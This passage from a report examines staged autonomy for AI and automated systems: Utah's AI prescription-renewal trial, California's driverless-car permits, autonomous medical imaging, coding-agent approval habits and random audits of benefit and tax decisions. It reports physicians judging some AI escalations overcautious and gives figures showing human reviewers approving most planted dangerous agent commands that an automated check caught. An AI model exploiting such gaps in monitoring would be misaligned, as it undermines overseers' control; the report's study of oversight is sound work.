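The agreement lists performance measures for each phase but sets no numerical pass marks. In phase one, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Physicians could disagree with half of the AI's recommendations and the count would still reach 250. The state would then have to decide whether that was good enough. For some measures, it is also unclear whether a higher number is better, since a high approval rate could mean that the system is efficient or careless. The agreement doesn't specify what would send the system back a phase, although the state can amend or cancel the agreement.

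Utah has been stricter with some newer trials, such as that of Nolla Health's system, which diagnoses acne and prescribes creams for it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage of such trials. A system can advance only if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks treatment, such as when the patient is pregnant. A severe adverse event returns the system to full review.

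### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions

Reports differ on how much physician review the first stage required. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Medical Economics (2026) also gave 250 decisions per class, but JAMA Health Forum gave 250 patients in total, which matches the signed text.

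Utah has since changed when the trial can move to its next stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the whole trial previously advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve each move. The January reports are therefore closer to the current rule than to the contract in force when they were published.

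The change could considerably increase the evidence. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes, and if the new groups follow these classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. A single gate of 250 prescriptions would have covered an average of about 28 per class. By the zero-failure arithmetic, 28 prescriptions without an error rule out only error rates above about 10%, compared with 1.2% for 250.

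A group can still contain drugs with very different risks. The group for preventing blood clots has five drugs, including aspirin and two much riskier blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. If most of its 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the whole group could advance with little evidence about the other drugs. Prescriptions also aren't fully independent of each other, because a mistake about one patient's health could affect several renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

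### The five-month results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

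| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Wants more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agrees | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

Neither report of the results gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one would have covered only 250 patients under the original terms, so the total may be in the low hundreds. The percentages are less reliable if the total is small. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would run from about 82% to 96%. With 1,000, it would run from about 89% to 93%.

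The zero-failure bound could apply to serious errors, but not to physicians' agreement with the AI, because they disagreed with it many times. About three months into the trial, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale, and that none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". If physicians had reviewed 250 requests by then, including 180 recommended renewals, and had found no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors among recommended renewals would be about 1.7%. The limit would be higher if the physicians had missed any serious errors, or if Doctronic had rated its own system's mistakes too leniently.

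The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about phase one, but physicians were approving every renewal, so the lack of reports reflects their work as well as the AI's. The same bound cannot be assumed to apply once the AI sends renewals to pharmacies by itself.

The office welcomed the system's caution and told TechTarget's readers, through its data sheet, that it was not rushing to make the system less cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might save patients some needless delays, but it would also change the system that physicians had been testing, and the agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after an update.

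### What agreement by either of two physicians means

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. This implies that, of the 65 disputed renewals per 1,000 requests, the second physician approved about 43 and neither physician approved the other 22.

This figure is good evidence that many of the disputes were matters of judgement. One doctor may want a new blood test where another would renew the drug without one. The cases most worth studying are the ones that neither doctor would approve.

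However, this figure is the share of renewals that at least one physician approved, not an accuracy rate. Second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the figure but never lower it. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, nobody checked it again. This rule produces a high figure even when the reviewers are careless. For example, if two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, about 99% of renewals would get at least one approval. The real figure is lower because the second physicians approved only about two thirds of the disputed renewals, which suggests that the first physicians had often noticed a real problem.

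*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages cannot confirm this. Testing it would require two physicians to judge the same requests separately, including undisputed ones, and preferably without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Whether the system advances could depend on which figure the state uses, 91% or 97%. If Doctronic had to meet the 95% standard that applies to the acne trial, it would fail on the first physician's opinion alone (91%) but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). An agreed pass mark would have to specify which figure counts.

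Both figures also depend on the information the AI had gathered. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledges that Surescripts records dispensed drugs but not the laboratory results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes that a full medical record may contain. A hospital might have told a patient to stop a drug while the prescription remained active in the database. If the patient did not mention this, the AI and two physicians who agreed with it could all be wrong.

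### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend the programme immediately. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because a doctor has to check each time whether the dose is still right and whether the drug still works and is still safe.

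Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), speaking for himself, that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the programme already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the data with them.

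This is a reasonable answer to the fear that patients were already receiving unchecked prescriptions, provided the physicians' review was effective. Doctors often accepted faulty advice in the experiments described earlier, which is a reason to test whether it was. The answer is weaker against the board's main objection, that physicians' judgement would be lost once they stopped reviewing renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in its own letter, while acknowledging that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase.

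Two weeks later, in its memorandum, the office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain patients' full medical records. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, but still serve those who declined. Doctors in emergency departments and on telehealth services often prescribe without full records, and Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah.

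The office conceded that these comparisons are imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term conditions. The office also argued that the drug list already left out the drugs for which full records matter most, but the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results for four drugs on the list: two blood thinners, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone. For the blood thinners and clopidogrel, it also proposed a physician visit at about day 90 and questions about bleeding before every refill.

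In response to some of the board's concerns, the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The board now also has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposed trials.

### The critiques by Mello and Bressman

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticised the trial in JAMA Health Forum in March. She found little evidence of how the system performed before launch, and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. It was also unclear who would be accountable for errors, since Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but the terms could have made that right much harder to use by limiting damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

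The state has acted on much of this. It published the five-month results and began an independent evaluation. Its office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the damages limit for renewals, and lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. An outside team tried to misuse the system and found potential weaknesses, although the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. But the published agreement rates still come from Doctronic's own physicians.

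Two of Mello's other concerns are harder to settle. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then discover unrelated problems. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician, which preserves some of these visits but not all. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Separate gates for each medication group would help with new kinds of drug, but not with changes to how readily the AI approves drugs already covered.

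Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, and that the state was mostly taking the company's word. Doctronic's main evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. But urgent care usually begins with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed since a doctor prescribed the drug.

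Utah can reply that phase one exists to collect this data, and that a physician reviews the AI's decisions before they reach the patient during that phase. This makes the launch much less risky than an immediate move to automatic renewals. Bressman's objection still has force, because a silent run could have produced similar data before the launch. TechTarget reports that Bressman went further in *Health Affairs*, proposing a licensing framework for clinical AI with common standards of readiness like those for doctors. A staged trial can partly serve the same purpose, but only if it is possible for the system to fail the trial.

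The benefits are also uncertain. Missed medication is associated with an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and easier renewals might prevent some of them. But about three months into the trial, the office reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measurements for the later phases.

### Still in phase one

In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. In October, however, the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) said a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended, as in phase one. The state has announced no move to phase two for any medication group.

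The agreement's initial 12 months also ended in October. In late November, the office's FAQ still gave October as the end date and described any continuation as the office's decision. It did not mention an extension. Without one, Doctronic would lose its exemption from the state's rules. The trial has produced no published results on renewals that reached a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

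Utah is meanwhile starting a similar trial with another company, August AI. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the trial will begin with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, and that its terms include clearer liability, better links to medical records and third-party evaluation.

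## Staged autonomy in driverless cars, medical imaging and coding agents

Utah decides whether Doctronic's system may advance but has set no numerical pass mark for it. California, by contrast, sets minimum test mileages for driverless cars, and a state agency also reviews safety evidence before deciding whether they may advance. Based on clinical studies, medical regulators let software read some images without a doctor. Users of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, have mostly decided for themselves how much autonomy to allow.

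### California's three permits

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each of three stages: testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them (offering them to the public, for example as taxis). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the current minimum mileages, and the California DMV (2026) lists the companies at each stage.

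| Permit | Test miles needed before the next permit | Holders, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 | 26 |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 | 6 |
| Deployment | None | 4 |

These mileages are for cars, and heavy trucks must drive ten times as many test miles. A deployment permit covers only certain places, hours, speeds and weather. Nuro, for example, may deploy vehicles in two counties, in fair weather, at up to 35 miles an hour. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a car company to drive at least 25,000 more test miles and update its safety evidence before changing such limits.

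The minimum mileages are weak evidence of safety by themselves. By the zero-failure arithmetic, 50,000 miles without a serious crash rule out only serious-crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic.

The DMV's decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. The DMV can ask outside experts to help assess it. Before allowing deployment, the department must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this term. California's officials thus have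 as much discretion as Utah's, but they require far more evidence before they use it.

A company can also avoid the later stages by keeping a person at the wheel. Tesla has a permit to test with a driver but has logged no test miles in California for six years, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Its ride service there has a human driver in every car, so the state treats it like a limousine company, as Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) explains. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, logged more than 13 million test miles and received seven approvals between 2014 and 2023.

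### How Cruise lost its permits

In San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned of this second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension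 would stay in force in the meantime.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, which put it back at the first stage. It never resumed commercial driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. Pony.ai had already gone back a stage after one of its cars hit barriers in the road. The DMV reinstated its permit in late 2022 but required a safety driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

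The DMV acted within about three weeks of the crash, but only because someone other than Cruise had told it what happened. A regulator that depends on a company's own account can miss an event for which the company should lose its permit. The 2026 rules give the DMV more information. They expand what companies must report, and since July they have let police officers issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law.

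### Waymo loses the freeways

California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate, without taking the whole fleet off the road. In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them continue on other streets.

Waymo had begun offering freeway trips in Los Angeles a year earlier. In spring 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to respond properly to freeway construction zones, with five incidents on 19 April alone (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, 2026). The company paused freeway trips in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed the trips in late July, after updating its software. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco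 freeway (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will decide when the cars can return to freeways. The company also paused freeway trips in other states. It is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it has gone back to the first stage on these roads.

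Overall, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo has a very large fleet, and the count does not show who caused the crashes.

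Closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a car could fail in most of them without much effect on the overall crash rate, even though each failure would endanger road workers. But if Waymo's figures are right and also hold on freeways, the ban makes passengers less safe when they switch to human drivers for these trips.

The DMV acted on the Burlingame incident even though it caused no collision or injury. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo has since filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control, after a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

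### Medical images that no doctor reads

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram. A few other systems report results without a doctor. The first in the United States was IDx-DR, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

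*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. To meet pass marks set in advance, the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Specialists at a separate reading centre determined the correct diagnoses, using more detailed images than the software had.

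If 240 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, roughly as in the trial, the software will miss about 31 of them and correctly clear about 689 of the other 760. About 4% of the people it clears will therefore have the disease and be told to come back in a year. The FDA accepted a known rate of missed disease in exchange for testing people who might otherwise not see a specialist.

To miss few abnormal chest X-rays, an autonomous system may have to leave most normal ones to radiologists. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, won European approval in 2022 to report X-rays it classifies as normal, while radiologists report the rest. Plesner and colleagues tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). It would have passed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist. By the same standard, the radiologists' original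 reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. But ChestLink would have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or about 8% of all the X-rays.

Adoption was slow after approval, at least at first. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, but in a large US database of insurance claims, Wu and colleagues counted only 15,097 claims for AI tests for diabetic retinopathy up to June 2023, five years after the FDA's decision.

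### Coding agents and autonomy by habit

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on its user's computer. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval, which means it never has to ask, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops. In effect, many users moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

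Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, not a loss of interest in supervising it. The reasons for the interruptions partly support this. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many mistakes users failed to notice. The users with 750 sessions were also unusual, since they had all signed up within the previous five months and must have averaged about five sessions a day.

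Other data suggest that users make most of their corrections after the agent finishes a turn. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to its work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts.

Users of coding agents grant autonomy out of habit, without testing the agent first. They do not decide in advance which errors matter, count them or set a limit. They turn off the approval prompts when they feel comfortable or get tired of answering them. Someone who has had 50 sessions without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 6% per session. If those sessions involved small edits, they are weak evidence that the agent can safely delete a database.

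From October 2025 to January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly and did not jump when Anthropic released better models, which also suggests that growing trust was at least part of the cause.

Out of habit, people can also focus their review on the wrong tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but an agent can also go wrong in more ways on a complex task.

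### What approval prompts catch

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, but people may also find a plan easier to judge because they know what they want built. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

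Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not report how often the check wrongly blocks safe commands, the equivalent of the false override rate.

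In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, starting with individual and small-team plans. In this mode, the agent acts without asking unless the check blocks an action, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The change in default is closer to a gate than a user's habit is, because Anthropic ran tests first. But the company itself chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

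Taking permission back can be harder than giving it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. In Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, users could not revoke the agent's access to a folder once they had granted it, even if that access included permission to delete files.

### Feedback, clear outcomes and outside authority

| Field | Who decides on promotion | Main evidence | Who can withdraw permission |
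|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | State agencies | Test miles, safety case, incident reports | State agencies |
| Medical imaging | Regulators, then each clinic | Studies with independently judged answers | Regulators or the clinic |
| Coding agents | Users, or the developer through its default settings | Users' experience, the developer's tests | Users or the developer, where the product allows it |

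Giving a system autonomy out of habit is least dangerous where mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. Broken code often fails within minutes, and a programmer can usually restore the previous version. Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. But some mistakes aren't immediately obvious. If an agent copies a password to a public website, its user may have hundreds more successful sessions before finding out.

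Missed eye disease is similar, because the patient goes home reassured and may not notice any damage for years. A clinic could use IDx-DR every day without learning how often it misses disease. The trial could measure this because specialists checked everyone for the disease, including the people the software had cleared.

Clear outcomes make a numerical pass mark possible. Specialists can grade a retina against an agreed scale, and a car that enters a closed lane has plainly made a mistake. Prescription renewals are harder to judge, as the disagreements between Utah's physicians showed.

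An outside authority matters most when the company benefits from a favourable assessment. Cruise withheld the evidence against itself and Waymo returned to the freeways with a fix that did not work, but the DMV could withdraw either company's permission without its consent. Nobody outside Anthropic has comparable control over Claude Code's default settings, though an employer can override them for its own staff.

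The benefits office seldom hears about its wrongful approvals, so it is more like the eye clinic than the programmer. It can set a numerical pass mark, but if it also runs the test and keeps the savings, it has the same conflict of interest as the driverless car companies, with no outside regulator like the DMV to overrule it.

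## Random checks on decisions already made

The benefits office hears little about its wrongful approvals, and under selective referral its reviewers see only the claims that stood out. To estimate how often its software errs across all claims, the office can use a random check, in which people review a random sample of decisions already made. The check comes too late to prevent errors and directly corrects only the few in the sample, but the office needs the error rate to tell whether its referral rule works and whether the software is ready for less review.

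### From the draw to the correction

The office first defines the population, the full list of decisions that the result will describe. A list of claims in payment, like the DWP's, would leave out refusals. If the list omits claims that the software closed because a document was missing, the office may overlook all the wrongful refusals among them. The office also has to choose whether to count decisions or money.

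A computer then draws decisions from the list at random. Staff must not swap a difficult file for an easier one, for instance when a claimant doesn't answer the phone, because the claims that are hardest to check may well contain the most errors.

Next, reviewers decide each sampled claim afresh, using payslips and calls to employers. They must not see what the software decided, so someone first has to remove the decision letter and payment history from the file. This is the judgement-first review described earlier, which was too expensive for 100,000 claims but is affordable for 1,000. If two reviewers each spend an hour on every sampled claim, the check takes 2,000 hours a year, a little more than one full-time employee works.

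The two reviewers work separately. When their answers differ, a third person who knows the rules well decides which answer is right, and the office compares that answer with the software's. The office should also keep the reviewers' original answers, which show how often they disagree. Frequent disagreement could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the rules are unclear. If the rules are unclear, a careful person might have made some of the same "errors" as the software.

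Finally, the office calculates the error rate and corrects each error it found, along with its cause. If the sample includes the cook's claim, for example, the office pays the arrears and asks how two months' pay came to be recorded as one. It can then search all its records for wages that suddenly doubled and reopen those claims, which may help many more people than the sample did.

### Why complaints and suspicious cases cannot replace the draw

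Checking suspicious cases finds more errors than checking random ones. The 10,000 claims that the office's software is least certain about contain 1,800 errors, so checking 1,000 of them would find about 180, compared with about 36 in 1,000 claims picked at random from all claims.

But the office's error rate across all claims is 3.6%, not 18%. The office can't work out that rate from the suspicious cases alone, because it would also need to know how often the software errs in the other 90,000 claims, which contain half of all the errors. Targeted checks can also confirm a prejudice. If the office looks for false claims mainly among restaurant workers, most of the false claims it finds will be theirs, which gives it a reason to keep looking there.

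Complaints and appeals have a similar problem, because the people affected decide whether to make them. Even a trend in complaints is hard to interpret. If complaints double, the software may have become worse, or the office may have put a complaints form on its website.

A random draw can favor some cases over others, as long as every case has a known chance of selection above zero. The office can then concentrate on the cases it cares about and correct for the unequal chances afterwards. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did this when it examined about 46,000 tax returns from 2001 to 2004, in its first study of taxpayers' compliance since 1988. According to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*, the IRS drew a disproportionate number of high-income returns so that researchers could reach valid conclusions about important subgroups.

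### How large the sample should be

If a random sample of *n* decisions has an error rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a sample of 1,000 claims with an error rate of 3.6%, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the office's true error rate is probably between 2.4% and 4.8%. To halve the margin, the office would need to check four times as many claims. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so an agency that made ten million decisions a year would get almost the same precision from checking 1,000 of them.

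A plain draw of 1,000 claims would include only about 200 refusals, which would leave a margin of about 4.2 points on the error rate for refusals. The office could instead draw 500 refusals and 500 approvals. With the usual figures, and reviewers who catch every error, it would on average find this:

| | Refusals | Approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
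| Decisions sampled | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate | 10% ± 2.6 points | 2% ± 1.2 points | |
| Decisions that each sampled one represents | 40 | 160 | |
| Estimated errors in the year | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 |

The 60 errors in 1,000 files do not mean that the office's error rate is 6%. Refusals make up half the sample but only a fifth of the decisions, so the office has to weight the two rates by their share of all decisions:

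0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The margin on this combined figure is about 1.1 points, slightly better than with a plain draw of the same size.

The formula works badly when reviewers find very few errors. Oklahoma's rate of improper payments in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was 0.15% for 2025, compared with a national average of 6.12%. KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026) reports that auditors reviewed 413 cases and found one error. If those cases are treated as a simple random sample, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.1% of cases. A rate measured in money is even less certain, because a single large payment can change it. Oklahoma probably does much better than average, but the sample is too small to estimate its rate to two decimal places.

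The office may also want to know whether a sample would include a particular fault. Suppose one employer's reporting error affects 50 claims, and the office checks 5% of its decisions. Each affected claim has a 95% chance of escaping the draw, so the chance that at least one is included is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

With a 1% sample, the chance would be only 39%.

Reviewers can miss the fault in a decision they check. At a 5% sampling rate, the sample will contain two or three of the 50 affected claims on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 92%. If reviewers catch only 30% of the errors they see, the chance that they catch at least one falls to 53%. They might then record it as a typing mistake and move on. The affected claims may also go to different reviewers, so nobody will see a pattern unless the office records the cause and the employer for every error.

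### What the reviewers miss

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does nothing about reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the office saved money by giving its 1,000 random claims to its ordinary reviewers, who catch 30% of errors and wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions. They would report an error rate of

0.30 × 3.6% + 0.01 × 96.4% ≈ 2.0%

The margin of error would be 0.9 points, so the office would conclude that its error rate was almost certainly below 3%, when it was really 3.6%. Checking 10,000 claims in the same way would make the office more confident of the wrong answer.

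If the office knows the share of errors its reviewers catch (d) and the share of correct decisions they wrongly override (f), perhaps from planted cases, it can estimate the true error rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by d − f. Here that gives 1.04 / 0.29, or about 3.6%. But the division increases the margin of error to about 3 points. To get back to 1.2 points, the office would have to check nearly 7,000 claims, even if it knew d and f exactly. Using two careful reviewers and 1,000 claims would be a better use of the money.

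Two reviewers working independently can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose each finds 27 genuine errors and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 20 of the first reviewer's 27, or about 74%. If the second reviewer found the same share of all errors, the total is about 36 (27 ÷ 0.74). Together they found 34, so both missed about two. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when they read the same incomplete file.

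The adjustment for missed errors can be very large. American random tax audits measure mistakes by taxpayers, but an unchallenged return that understates income is like a wrongful approval. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers the IRS's estimates for 2014 to 2016, in which the audits alone implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS then used a statistical technique to allow for what examiners had missed, which raised the figure to $278 billion, so nearly half of the official estimate is tax that no examiner found.

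The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since examiners do miss things, but the result depends heavily on how well the IRS models what they miss. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* calls for better measurement of what audits fail to detect and for the IRS to publish its estimates on schedule.

### Random cases in German tax offices

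German law requires random checks in automated tax assessment. When someone files an income tax return, software compares it with other data and applies risk rules. If the return triggers no rule, the tax office can issue the assessment without any official having read the return. According to *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), the annual report of Bavaria's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, the software raised no flags on 37.3% of the state's 5.3 million returns for 2020, and on 51% of those in the division that handles mainly wages and pensions. For the other returns, officials are supposed to check only the flagged points.

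Since a 2016 reform, the Fiscal Code has required such systems to randomly select a sufficient number of cases for officials to check in full. Officials must check more than the flagged points in these cases, because the purpose is to find what the risk rules miss. The tax authority in Rhineland-Palatinate set the share of cases selected at random at 3% and later cut it to 2%, the rate in the other states. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000. With a sample that large, the authority could measure an error rate of 3.6% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

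Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's auditors, examined 488 randomly selected assessments from four tax offices and found that officials had handled 293 of them (60%) inadequately. In total, the officials had set the tax about €175,000 too low. The 60% includes cases in which an official had not investigated enough, so it is not the share of tax bills that were wrong.

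The auditors saw no difference in how thoroughly officials checked random cases and ordinary flagged ones. Taxpayers no longer send in most of their receipts, so a comprehensive check often means asking for them, but officials made further enquiries in only one random case in five. When the figures looked doubtful, they often skipped even simple checks, such as checking the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace.

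An official who checks only the flagged points in a randomly drawn case can't discover what the software failed to flag, so the risk rules will appear to miss almost nothing. This undermines the purpose of the draw, because the national working groups that adjust the rules rely mostly on data from random cases. In nearly 40% of the cases the auditors examined, staff had also entered the taxpayer's own figures incorrectly, often in the wrong field.

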